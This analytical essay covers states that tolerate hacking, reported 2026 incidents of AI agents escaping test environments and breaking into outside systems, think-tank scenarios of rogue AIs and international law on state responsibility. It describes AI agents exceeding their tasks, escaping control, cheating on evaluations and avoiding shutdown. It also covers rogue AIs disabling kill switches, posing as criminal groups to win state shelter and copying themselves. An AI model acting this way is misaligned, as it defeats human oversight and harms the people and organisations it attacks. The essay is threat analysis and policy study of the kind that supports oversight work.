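Albanese complained to Altman when they spoke in New York during the UN General Assembly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. OpenAI gave technical information directly to the affected organisations. There is no public sign that Washington helped Australia or that Australia asked it to, though American officials may have helped in private. Whether Australia asked matters because refusing a request for help is much stronger evidence of tolerance than silence.

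Over the summer, OpenAI's agents also tried to break into the US Department of Education's website, but failed. In Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It had not become law by early December 2026.

California acted first when Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of these incidents public. The figure counts losses of control, not successful attacks. The complaint also covers the Australian websites, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

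On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent also allegedly escaped its test environment during a training run and accessed an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. If that is accurate, OpenAI had become much better at detecting escapes than at stopping them.

California wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the $500,000 or more that OpenAI says it spends each day reviewing its agents' past activity. A court might count violations differently, for instance by treating each misleading statement as one, but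 an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more than these penalties.

No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, as the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He has a point that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. In July Anthropic revealed that its own agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations, which it has not named. It told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar intrusion into Australian government websites. But the suit also concerns what OpenAI told the public about its safety practices, and OpenAI cannot defend those statements by pointing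 to other companies' accidents.

### Leniency towards a national company

On one view, the United States meets all the conditions for state tolerance. The Hugging Face attack was public knowledge from July onwards. The federal government has authority over OpenAI and its American data centres, so it could have demanded stricter limits on testing. If it held back because it wants American companies to lead in AI, the country keeps the benefits of a valuable company while foreigners bear part of the risk. Russia's leniency towards ransomware groups divides benefits and risks in the same way.

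The opposite view is that Washington gains nothing from the intrusions and so has no reason to protect them. A ransomware gang earns its money by attacking people, so a government that stops the attacks also ends the income. OpenAI earned nothing from entering a Medicare database, and Washington can benefit from the company without the intrusions. OpenAI also stopped the agents itself and reported what they had done, though late. California, which is part of the American system of government, is suing. And if declining to prosecute counts as tolerance, then Australia tolerated an attack on its own health system.

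The second view is more convincing for the intrusions themselves, because Washington did not knowingly leave a hacking operation running, as Moscow does. The first view is stronger for the risky testing that led to them. Stricter rules would slow American companies and raise their costs, which gives Washington an incentive to look away. Whether such carelessness could breach a duty of due diligence is a separate legal question.

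A clearer test would come if a foreign government asked Washington to make a company halt dangerous tests and Washington refused. Such a request could come from many countries, since OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

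## A rogue AI under a state's protection: the 2026 scenario and its critics

OpenAI could stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face because it controlled the computers they ran on and wanted them stopped. A rogue AI would be much harder to contain if the owner of its machines, and the owner's government, preferred to leave it running. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, considered that possibility in a March 2026 report on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, or HACCAs. Its researchers call a state sheltering such an AI highly speculative but think governments should prepare for it.

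### An AI with the skills of a ransomware gang

To count as a HACCA, an AI would have to match what about ten experienced hackers could do in several months with up to $1 million. This benchmark comes from a five-level RAND scale of hacking operations. Gangs such as Conti and REvil are at the third level, and the top level covers state projects with up to 1,000 people and $1 billion. A HACCA would also have to obtain and pay for the machines it ran on, coordinate its copies and keep going when people tried to shut it down.

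States would probably build the first HACCAs. Two of the researchers wrote in Just Security, an online journal, that governments and other attackers have "powerful incentives" to develop such systems. A HACCA could spy on many networks at once, or launch attacks that now take months of human preparation. The first would cost tens of millions of dollars, so perhaps only the United States and China could afford them, and both might decide that early versions were too unreliable to use. As costs fell, others could follow. In the HACCA report's illustrative timeline, countries such as Russia, Iran and North Korea, and possibly organised criminals, could run HACCAs one to three years after the first appeared, and skilled individuals with a few thousand dollars could do so after three to seven years.

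An operator could lose control of an AI if it pursued something other than the operator's goal, if an enemy tampered with it, or if several agents interacted in ways that nobody planned. The first AIs to escape would probably not last long, since an AI that can't earn or steal enough to pay for its computing soon stops running.

Even without a human-like wish to survive, an AI that pursues a long task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then finish the task. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses research by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, into whether AIs could start unauthorised operations inside AI companies. It traces the motive for such operations to training, which rewards models for solving problems by any means they find, or for convincing people that they have. METR found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation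 tasks". Negotiating with a government is far more extreme than cheating on a test, but both can result from an AI pursuing an ordinary goal too hard.

### Trading shelter for money or secrets

Every copy of an AI needs chips, electricity and a building to house them, and the authorities can find the building and cut the power. The HACCA report argues that a government or a corrupt official could shelter the AI from this by giving it territory and legal cover. In return, the AI could provide money or technology, much as a contractor works for a state.

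The researchers expect that a rogue AI would find protection most easily in a weak state. It could offer revenue in return for a safe base, as Myanmar's scam gangs do with militias. It would not need a deal with the central government, because a militia or a few officials could protect it. Over time it might weaken or take over the local authorities and become what the researchers call a "digital warlord".

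A stronger, hostile state could offer more, including equipment, help buying parts and the threat of military retaliation against anyone who attacked the AI. In return, it might want stolen intelligence or new technology. The researchers think this arrangement is less likely, because the AI could behave unreliably or turn on its protector, and other countries might threaten the host. They make an exception for isolated states such as North Korea, which already uses theft to fund its weapons.

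A militia can offer a rogue AI impunity, but it can't easily supply a data centre full of advanced chips. A hostile state with a large technology industry might have the chips, but it has more computers at home for the AI to damage and more engineers who could recognise the danger. North Korea has little to fear from damage at home, but sanctions make it hard to import the chips.

### Three conditions and a problem of trust

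The HACCA report sets three conditions for such a deal. First, the AI would need to be very good at negotiation, diplomacy and manipulation, well beyond what a hacking campaign requires. It would have to exploit the conflicting interests of many people and governments, which even states often fail to do.

State officials would also be extremely wary of an autonomous AI with its own goals, so it might need to pose as a group of people or find human helpers.

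The third condition is that the AI could resist attempts to take it over or copy it. The researchers expect China, Russia and the United States to see a diplomatically capable rogue AI as a threat. Because making a deal with the AI and leaving it alone would both be risky, these powers might prefer to gain control of it by technical means.

The third condition seems the hardest to meet, because a protector would have physical access to the machines. A government would have little reason to pay an AI for stolen secrets if its own engineers could copy the AI's files and run a second version. But the copy might be as uncontrollable as the original. A cautious government would then destroy both, while a reckless one might put the copy to work, and it could escape too.

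The three conditions also overlap, so multiplying their small probabilities as if the conditions were independent would be a mistake. An AI persuasive enough to win over a government could probably recruit human helpers too, although being persuasive would not stop an engineer from copying its files.

The shelter scenario also has a timing problem, because the AI has to be capable enough to bargain with a government but still weak enough to need one. If its abilities grew very quickly, it might pass through that stage before anyone had time to make a deal. The scenario is therefore most relevant if AI systems improve gradually after they escape.

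### Shelter without a bargain

A state could also protect a rogue AI that it had built itself. Malware has sometimes contained a "kill switch" that its developer or outsiders could use to disable it. According to the HACCA report, a rogue HACCA could persist if it had no such switch, if it had disabled the switch, or if its developer refused to use it. In the last case, the state could protect the HACCA without any negotiation by leaving the switch unused.

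The report's fictional example, set in 2029, suggests why a government might keep quiet. American intelligence agencies test a HACCA in a closed environment, and it escapes into a classified network. The agencies believe they have removed it. Months later an unknown group starts attacking cloud companies, and Western researchers blame China until Chinese researchers report attacks on Chinese companies too. The American analysts recognise their own system but can't tell the public.

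In that story, the agencies can no longer stop the AI. A government with a working kill switch could also be tempted to stay silent, because using the switch might reveal that the AI was its weapon, and because the escaped AI might still be doing useful damage to a rival.

States might deliberately build some AI weapons without an off switch. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, suggest that states may want a "cyber dead hand", an AI that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed the government or cut it off from the internet. They expect this to appeal to smaller powers that can't afford nuclear weapons. A dead hand deters an enemy only if the enemy can't disable it, so its owner has a reason to leave out controls that an enemy might capture, even though the owner would need those controls if the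 AI escaped.

AI companies have started to build kill switches, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), but researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

A host could also shelter a rogue AI by mistake. The HACCA report describes an AI that poses as a criminal group looking for a remote place to run its computers. An official who already takes money from gangs, and rarely asks who is behind them, might treat it as another customer. Nobody has publicly identified the operator of exploit_agent, the automated hacking system that Google found, and the government of the country where the server was located may not know either.

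Officials could easily make this mistake because they expect their opponents to be human. Generous and colleagues write that defence planning focuses on people, whether or not they work for a state, and overlooks a powerful AI acting on its own.

Mistaken shelter is probably the most plausible route. The AI would still have to deceive people, but it would not need to negotiate with a government openly as an AI. The host government would only have to keep tolerating hacking, as it already does, and would not know that it was also tolerating a rogue AI.

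### What the host believes about the damage

Such a mistake can have a large effect. In the earlier invented example, a host state that tolerates hacking gains 40 and saves 10 in enforcement costs, a total of 50. If the hackers are a human gang that spares victims at home, the state expects to lose 30. If they are a rogue AI that doesn't spare them, the state's share of the worldwide damage rises from 1 to 5 per cent and its expected loss rises to 70.

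An informed host therefore shuts the AI down, but a host that mistakes the AI for a gang leaves it running and believes it gains 20 when it actually loses 20.

Most governments would be unsure which case they were in. Let q be the probability that the host assigns to the hacker being a rogue AI. Its expected loss from tolerance is then

30(1 – q) + 70q = 30 + 40q

The expected loss reaches 50 when q is 0.5, so the host acts only if it thinks a rogue AI is more likely than a human gang. Other states could change its decision without new sanctions. If their evidence raised q from 0.3 to 0.6, the expected loss would rise from 42 to 54. The host would have to believe the evidence, though, and a hostile government might suspect a trick to make it shut down useful hackers.

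A host that knows the truth may still not act. Tolerance would be worthwhile again if the AI paid the host more than 60, instead of 40, or spared enough local victims to bring the host's share of the damage below 3 per cent. The HACCA report warns that an escaped weapon might keep pursuing its original mission, such as destroying a particular adversary. That could do terrible damage to the adversary but little to the state that built the weapon.

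The state that built the AI may also lose more by stopping it. Suppose that shutting it down would expose a secret programme, so that the state would lose 35 from enforcement rather than 10. By tolerating the AI, the state would gain 40 and avoid that loss of 35, for a total of 75, so even a well-informed government would accept a loss of 70 to keep its secret.

In a weak state, the person who decides whether to protect the AI may bear almost none of the damage. If a militia commander receives 5 in rent and expects to lose only 1, he will protect the AI even if the country as a whole loses far more than it gains, and warning the capital would do little good.

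### Copies, weapons and protectors

In METR's 2024 model of rogue replication, an AI might instead survive by copying itself. METR treats self-copying as the ability that could put an AI beyond human control, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers. The review defines autonomous replication as the ability to make copies, spread them across computing infrastructure and adapt to obstacles without human help. Copies that earned money more efficiently or resisted interference better would outcompete the others.

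In this model, the AI survives through its many copies, so it doesn't need a protector as much as an AI in one data centre does. The host state still matters because each copy runs on hardware in some country. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the resulting problem that no single party has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere once a self-copying population is loose. Two researchers at the think tank behind the HACCA report go further and argue that existing legal and policy frameworks don't fit AI agents of this kind, according to IAPS's *In Foreign Affairs*.

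*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) gives states a larger role. The story branches off from *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress. It begins in mid-2026 with the open release of a model that can copy itself, and by November about 100,000 rogue AIs are running. Governments gave about 20,000 of them their starting resources and use them for cyberwarfare, because these AIs are hard to trace to a country and take risks that human operators would avoid.

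Another 70 per cent mainly earn money, and most of them send some of it to the people or companies that launched them. Not all of them fit the strict definition of a rogue AI, because many still do what their operators wanted, even though nobody can stop them.

In the scenario, many countries make it a crime to pay or assist rogue AIs, but others welcome the extra labour. Those governments only have to decide not to pass a law, so no AI has to win over a president. Cloud companies also oppose stricter identity checks because rogue AIs are good customers. One cloud company realises that a highly capable AI is renting its machines. If it told the authorities, they would probably confiscate its equipment without compensation, so someone at the company copies the AI and sells access to it instead. A real rule that punished people for reporting a rogue AI would create the same incentive.

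But Ånestrand also expects rogue AIs to bring governments together. In his story, constant crises and then the escape of a much more capable system push the United States and China to cooperate more closely than in the original scenario. This is a useful counterpoint to the HACCA report, because a danger to everyone can also make it harder for a rogue AI to find a state that will protect it.

His dates were too early. November 2026 has passed with no public sign of 100,000 rogue AIs. That counts against his forecast of how fast they would spread, but not necessarily his account of the incentives.

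In Dubber and Lazar's account, the state builds the dangerous AI rather than protecting it later. They argued in 2025 that loss of control doesn't require superintelligence. Security analysts often divide a cyberattack into seven stages, from studying the target to achieving the final goal. Existing AI tools could already handle the first six with little or no human help, so what remained was to automate the last stage and join the tools together. Dubber and Lazar expect an arms race to push states into using AI cyberweapons before fully testing them.

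They also answer three objections, one of which is that autonomous agents are too fragile to cope with unexpected situations. They reply that computer networks follow well-defined rules, which makes them easier for software to deal with than a battlefield. WannaCry and NotPetya, two malicious programs that spread around the world in 2017, did more than $14 billion of damage without being able to adapt.

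Another objection is that defenders would notice an AI model moving between machines because its files are so large. Dubber and Lazar point to past breaches in which hundreds of gigabytes left a network before anyone reacted. Their answer is reasonable on detection, but the files of leading models can run to terabytes. The AI would also need enough suitable chips wherever it moved, and a shortage of them may limit it more than the risk of discovery does.

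Finally, Dubber and Lazar doubt that an international ban would work. Hacking tools are cheap and deniable, and a state can't prove what it has without making its methods useless. Leaked code also spreads quickly, as it did after a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. They do want states to refrain from giving such weapons to proxies, who may lack the discipline to use them safely. For countries such as Russia, the distance that lets a government deny responsibility for a proxy also makes it harder to prevent an escape.

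### Stopping it without the host's help

If a host state refuses to act, other states might look for a way to stop the AI without that state's consent. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options that the United States could in theory carry out alone and at short notice. It assumes an extreme case in which the AI has spread, or is likely to spread, around the world and poses an imminent threat of catastrophe.

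The first option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The damage is also very hard to predict, because buildings weaken the pulse. Metal siding and a lack of windows can cut its strength to a tenth, and large data centres may be especially well shielded. The pulse could wreck power grids while leaving much of the AI's hardware intact. The attack would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers.

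Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but the internet has no off switch. Vermeer considered three ways to do it:

- **Stopping the largest networks from directing traffic.** The United States would need control of nearly all of them, and many are based abroad.
- **Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses.** This looks more practical, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are based in the United States. But saved copies of the records would keep much of the system going for about a day, and a capable AI might not need it.
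- **Disconnecting the physical links.** There are more than 1,500 exchange points, by one count, and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private connections would remain.

Even a successful internet shutdown would only slow the AI's spread. People would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise the search without the internet. The shutdown would also disrupt hospitals, banks and utilities.

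The last option is to fight the rogue AI with other AI programs. One kind would copy itself across the internet and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Another would search for the rogue AI and delete it. Nobody knows whether either would work, and these programs could themselves get out of control.

Vermeer concluded that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, and that countries should plan together before a crisis. He excluded more local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which he thought would probably be better where the targets are known. These are also the measures a willing host can take most easily.

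An AI that relied on a state's protection would be a different target from the one Vermeer studied. If it stayed mostly in one country, outsiders might have only a few buildings to deal with. But they could not cut the power there without the host's agreement, an attack or sabotage, so a technical search for copies could become a confrontation between states.

### Could policing keep rogue AIs rare?

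The HACCA report also describes a milder outcome, in which rogue HACCAs become the "roaches of the internet". They take over poorly protected computers and cause trouble, but the authorities work steadily to keep their numbers stable, much as they do with cybercriminals. Rogue AIs might not sustain themselves at all if spare computing power is scarce or other AI agents compete for it.

The history of ransomware partly supports this outcome, since police operations broke up large groups and ransom payments fell. But new groups kept appearing, many of them safe in Russia.

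A small safe haven could make a large difference to AIs that copy themselves. In a made-up example, there are 100 copies at the start, 90 in countries that cooperate and 10 in a country that doesn't. Each month the number in each country grows by 30 per cent, and then the cooperating countries remove 40 per cent of theirs.

| Month | Copies in cooperating countries | Copies in the tolerant country | Total |
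|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 6 | 20 | 48 | 69 |
| 12 | 5 | 233 | 238 |

*Figures are rounded.*

The total falls for the first few months, so the policy seems to be working. By the end of the year the total has more than doubled, and almost all the copies are in the tolerant country. In reality, growth would slow when that country ran out of suitable chips, so it matters which countries can buy them. If the tolerant country had only enough chips for 20 copies, the total would settle at just over 20.

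So the milder outcome is plausible for early rogue AIs, especially if they need scarce hardware. The HACCA report names two developments that could change that. One is state protection, and the other is a new method that lets an AI keep learning with few resources after it escapes. Such a method might help defenders even more, since AI companies have far more resources than an escaped AI and don't have to hide.

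### Does 2028 to 2030 still look right?

The HACCA report suggests HACCAs could become feasible between 2028 and 2030. This estimate is based on time horizons, which measure AI ability by how long a task would take a human expert. An AI with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The researchers used one month of work, about 192 hours, as a rough threshold for a HACCA and assumed that past rates of progress would continue.

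| Type of task | Starting time horizon | Time to double | Doublings needed | Estimated date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 50% success | 6 hours 34 minutes (December 2025) | 7 months | 4.9 | Late 2028 |
| Hacking, 50% success | 1 hour 20 minutes (about mid-2025) | 8 months | 7.2 | Spring 2030 |
| Software, 80% success | 55 minutes (December 2025) | 7 months | 7.7 | Mid-2030 |

The first two rows are the report's own estimates. The third applies the same method to the report's figure for a higher success rate, and shows how much the estimate depends on reliability. Reliability matters in hacking because one failed step can expose a whole operation. An attacker who can easily retry a failed step might be able to use a less reliable AI, and so have one sooner. If a HACCA needed a six-month horizon instead of one month, the report's range would move to between 2030 and early 2032.

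Evidence from 2026 suggests hacking ability is arriving at the early end of this range or sooner. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still judged that AI agents could not operate alone long enough to cause a loss-of-control scenario. They lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. By May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) had reported experiments in which models broke into machines and copied themselves, including in a chain across distant locations.

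The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also roamed the internet unchecked for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. Google's November forecast implies that sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks will arrive by May 2027. That is well over a year before the earliest date in the HACCA report, although a single attack is much less demanding than a campaign lasting months.

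There is less evidence that an AI could support itself after an escape. OpenAI's agents never had to, because they ran on the company's own computers. Copying files between machines in an experiment also doesn't show that an AI could pay its bills for months while companies and police were looking for it.

If a state or a militia supplied the chips and electricity, a rogue AI would not have to find them itself. A sheltered rogue AI could therefore become feasible before one that can survive alone. So could a HACCA that still obeys its operators, because they can rent the machines and restart it after a shutdown.

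## When a state is legally responsible for hacking from its territory

A state that shelters hackers usually denies any part in what they do. Under international law, a victim can still hold the state responsible in two ways. It can attribute the hacking to the state, which makes the hacking the state's own act, or it can accuse the state of lacking due diligence for failing to stop harm that others were doing from its territory. In either case, a responsible state must end its wrongful conduct and make full reparation.

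Most of the general rules come from the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts that works for the UN. The 59 articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat many of them as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and believe that they must. A state is responsible only if conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Inaction can count as conduct. When the police ignore a ransomware gang, their inaction is attributable to the state, so the dispute is about whether the state had an obligation to act.

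### Hacking that counts as the state's own

Four of the articles matter most for hackers.

| Article | Whose conduct becomes the state's | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | State organs, such as armed forces and intelligence services | North Korean hackers who work for its spy agency |
| 5 | Bodies that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority | A company with legal powers to run cyber operations |
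| 8 | People who act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | Evil Corp, in attacks that Russian intelligence allegedly ordered before 2019 |
| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state acknowledges and adopts as its own | Volunteers whose attack a government later claims as its own |

Article 5 covers a body only while it is using its official powers. A militia that polices a border under national law could qualify, but renting land to scammers would probably be private conduct.

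Under Article 11, a state is responsible for private hacking if it adopts the conduct as its own, but public approval alone is not enough. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held that the continuing occupation became Iran's act once its leader endorsed it and decided to keep the hostages. In 2017 Vladimir Putin discussed the "theoretical possibility" that patriotic Russian hackers had interfered in American elections. Chatham House thinks such remarks are unlikely to be enough on their own. Bringing a convicted hacker home in a prisoner exchange also doesn't make the state responsible for his thefts.

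### Effective and overall control

Most disputes about proxies concern the meaning of "control" in Article 8. The stricter test comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*. Nicaragua had sued the United States for supporting the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. The court held the United States responsible for its own planning, direction and support, but not for everything the contras did. To hold the United States responsible for the contras' violations, Nicaragua had to show that it had effective control of the particular operations in which they happened. The International Law Commission's commentary (2001) explains that a general situation of dependence and support was not enough.

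In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It asked whether Yugoslavia had overall control of the Bosnian Serb forces. To have that control, Yugoslavia had to help plan and supervise their military operations as well as pay and equip them, but it did not have to direct each attack. The commission pointed out that the tribunal was deciding one man's criminal guilt and which laws of war applied, rather than whether a state was responsible. In 2007 the International Court of Justice kept the effective control test for state responsibility and rejected overall control as too broad.

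Tolerated criminals usually meet neither test. To show effective control over a Russian ransomware gang, a victim would have to prove that officials directed particular break-ins, but the gang normally picks its own victims. Overall control doesn't require this proof, but the state must still help organise the group's operations. Ransomware gangs write or rent their own software and live on ransoms. If they pay officials for protection, the money goes from the gang to officials, not from the state to the group as the tribunal had in mind. Telling criminals which countries to spare doesn't amount to control over the attacks they make.

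Chatham House thinks LockBit would be unlikely to qualify. Evil Corp may be different if Britain's claims about it are true. Any attacks that Russian intelligence ordered could count as Russia's, while the gang's ordinary extortion would remain private, as most of the contras' conduct did.

Some lawyers want a lower threshold for state responsibility, such as "soft control". They argue that the existing tests date from a time when armed groups depended on governments for weapons, whereas hackers can buy their tools cheaply or download them. ARTEX, a free program that gives spies and thieves the same AI agents, strengthens their argument. But states that benefit from the current rules would have to agree to change them. Chatham House thinks it more useful to hold states responsible for harbouring and inciting hackers.

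The rule on complicity doesn't fill the gap either. Article 16 makes a state responsible for knowingly helping another state commit a wrongful act, and it doesn't mention private groups. It might cover a country that knowingly let North Korea's hackers work from its territory, but not one that did the same for a ransomware gang.

### The duty to stop other people's hacking

Under the due diligence rule, a state can be responsible for hacking from its territory without proof that it controlled the hackers. The leading case is *Corfu Channel*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1949. In 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The court never established who laid the mines. But Albania had been watching the strait closely, and the court concluded that nobody could have mined it without Albania's knowledge. Albania had failed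 to warn the ships, so it had to pay compensation. The ruling rested partly on every state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of other states.

The court held that control of territory did not by itself prove that Albania knew about the mines. But because a victim can't easily investigate inside another country, it allowed Britain to rely more heavily on circumstantial evidence.

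*Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but non-binding study by legal experts, applies the principle to cyberspace. Under its Rule 6, a state must exercise due diligence to keep hackers from using its territory, or networks under its governmental control, for operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to end such an operation. The experts thought a state could breach the duty if it did not know about an operation but should have. But they did not think it had to monitor every network for such operations.

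A government that receives the internet addresses and times of an attack from the victim can hardly claim ignorance. Without such a warning, knowledge is harder to infer than in Albania's case, because a lookout can see a ship laying mines but not what a rented server is doing. Governments still disagree about whether "should have known" is enough to make a state responsible, and whether a state has to prevent attacks or only stop those under way.

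The measures a state must take depend on what it can do, and it may try and fail without breaching the duty. It could disconnect a server, preserve its records, arrest the user or answer another country's request for help. Myanmar's junta could argue that it can't raid militia compounds during a civil war, but that argument doesn't apply to Yangon, where its police can make arrests.

States disagree over whether the duty of due diligence binds them in cyberspace. In March 2026 Chatham House found that most states with published legal positions regarded the duty as binding. The European Union and the African Union took the same view in their common positions. The United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand do not accept that due diligence is customary law. They can support the UN's voluntary norm against knowingly allowing wrongful acts from their territory without accepting a legal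 duty.

The majority carries limited weight because many governments have published no position of their own, and customary law also depends on what states do. The duty would place a heavy burden on some of the countries that reject it. The United States, for example, hosts a large share of the world's computing and most of the leading AI companies, so it would have to answer many complaints. But these countries also suffer heavily from ransomware, and rejecting the duty weakens any legal claim against Russia for tolerating it.

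### A spy agency's agent that exceeds its orders

Suppose an intelligence service tells an AI agent to copy files from a foreign ministry, and the agent also deletes the ministry's records. The service is a state organ, and under Article 7 a state is responsible for its organs' official conduct even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The government therefore can't avoid responsibility by arguing that the service went too far.

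An AI's own actions are harder to attribute to a state, since the AI is neither an official nor a person. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* states that the actions of AI agents are "not directly attributable to a state". Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, avoids this problem by treating the decision to deploy the agent as the state's conduct. The deletion is then a consequence of that decision, and the remaining question is whether the state legally caused it. This is better than treating the software as a disobedient officer, because it puts the responsibility on the people who released the software.

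Whether intent matters depends on which rule the agent broke. Most specialists think a state breaches the ban on the use of force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter only if it meant to use force. Under the version of this requirement that most of them favour, a state that intended only to spy would not breach the ban if its software did violent damage by mistake.

Buchan disagrees that a breach requires intent. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it was using an outdated map. Other scholars note that China did not accuse the United States of breaching the ban, and infer that intent is required. Buchan replies that China called the bombing an attack and a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not". This gives his view some support, but it is an inference from words spoken in anger within a day of the bombing.

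His evidence from recent government statements is stronger. Australia and New Zealand consider the "intended or reasonably expected" effects of a cyber operation, and the word "or" implies that expected effects can be enough without intent. The United States, however, listed intent in 2012 as one of several relevant factors.

Buchan would ask whether the damage would have happened without the deployment and whether a reasonable state would have foreseen it, rather than whether the state intended it. A state that releases an agent without being reasonably confident about its behaviour would be responsible for almost anything the agent does. If an enemy hijacked the agent, the state would still be responsible if it should have seen the weakness, but probably not if it had tested the agent well and the attack was unprecedented. Marques, another scholar of law and cybersecurity, reached a similar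 conclusion in March 2026. He thinks governments can hardly call the poisoning of an AI's training data unforeseeable when the technique is so well known.

The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) reports on a workshop of legal and military experts in November 2025. The participants concluded overall that AI makes cyber operations larger, more evasive and easier to launch, but does not change them enough to put them outside existing law. Some were less sure because the technology changes so quickly. They mostly discussed the law of war rather than host states.

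Workshop participants also warned that malware which rewrites its own code may have effects that are hard to predict, and that available tests often can't remove the uncertainty. A government could use this to argue that nobody could have foreseen the damage. Buchan answers that a state should not release an agent it lacks confidence in, a rule that could in practice forbid many AI weapons.

He also considered spying software that decides to delete data to meet its goals, and thought technology had not yet reached that point. In mid-2026 OpenAI's models broke into outside systems while pursuing tasks that didn't call for it. The models copied data rather than destroying it, but a state would now find it much harder to claim that it never imagined an agent exceeding its task.

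Causation can also fail when several attackers hit the same target. Under the usual "but for" test, a state's conduct is a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. If several countries' agents independently disable the same network, each country can argue that the others would have caused the harm anyway. Buchan discusses an alternative test from national legal systems, but finds little sign that international courts have adopted it.

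Many intrusions do too little damage to count as force, so the victim needs another rule. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, sorts governments by what they think sovereignty protects:

- **Any unauthorised access is a violation.** France and the African Union take this view, and Austria extends it to industrial espionage.
- **Only certain effects are a violation.** Most Western and like-minded states require physical damage, lost functionality or interference with government functions.
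- **Sovereignty may not be a separate rule at all.** Britain does not accept that it is one in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position.

Under the effects test, deleting a ministry's records might breach sovereignty, but quietly copying them probably would not. So even if China directed the GTG-1002 hackers, who used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, some of the affected governments could struggle to say which rule China broke. Stealing an advanced AI model's files raises the same problem, because the original keeps working while the thief gains a copy that nobody can recall. Kurosaki thinks the law is moving towards the stricter French and African view, partly because more governments now want to protect their own AI. The states with the most capable spies have not yet accepted that view.

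### A criminal's agent on rented servers

Suppose a criminal launches an AI agent from rented servers in a state's territory and leaves it to find victims. Under Article 8, the attack would be the state's own conduct only if officials had given the criminal instructions or controlled the operation; the servers' location alone would not be enough.

A criminal may live in one country, rent servers in a second and route traffic through a third. Each government can have its own duty to act, depending on what it knows and can do. The government where the servers are located can disconnect them, and the one where the criminal lives can make an arrest. When several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the victim state can pursue each of them, but it can't collect more compensation than it lost.

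The host state's duty depends on its own knowledge and conduct, not on the criminal's intent, which matters for a prosecution. The government must know that someone is using its territory for serious harm, but it does not have to know that the attacker uses AI. A detailed complaint would normally be enough to establish that knowledge. Public sanctions against a hosting company are weaker evidence, since they show that the company serves criminals but not that a particular attack is under way. If the government had ignored complaints about the same company for years, its claim of ignorance would be much less believable.

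Russia has arrested members of REvil and people linked to Cryptex, so Chatham House somewhat overstates the case when it says Russia has shown no sign of investigating the large amount of cybercrime from its territory. But a few arrests don't excuse Russia from acting on other operations it knows about. If the duty binds Russia, its long inaction against the alleged leader of Conti and Trickbot is probably a better basis for a claim than trying to prove that it controls those groups.

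AI also shortens the time a host state has to react. If an agent can gain privileged access within three hours, even an honest police force may receive the complaint after the theft. Due diligence is therefore more useful against a campaign that runs for weeks from the same company's servers than against a single break-in.

### A rogue AI with no operator

If nobody operates a rogue AI, there is no human hacker whose orders the victim state can trace. Article 8 refers to a "person or group of persons", and software is neither. The state hosting the machines would not be responsible for the AI's acts merely because they happened on its territory.

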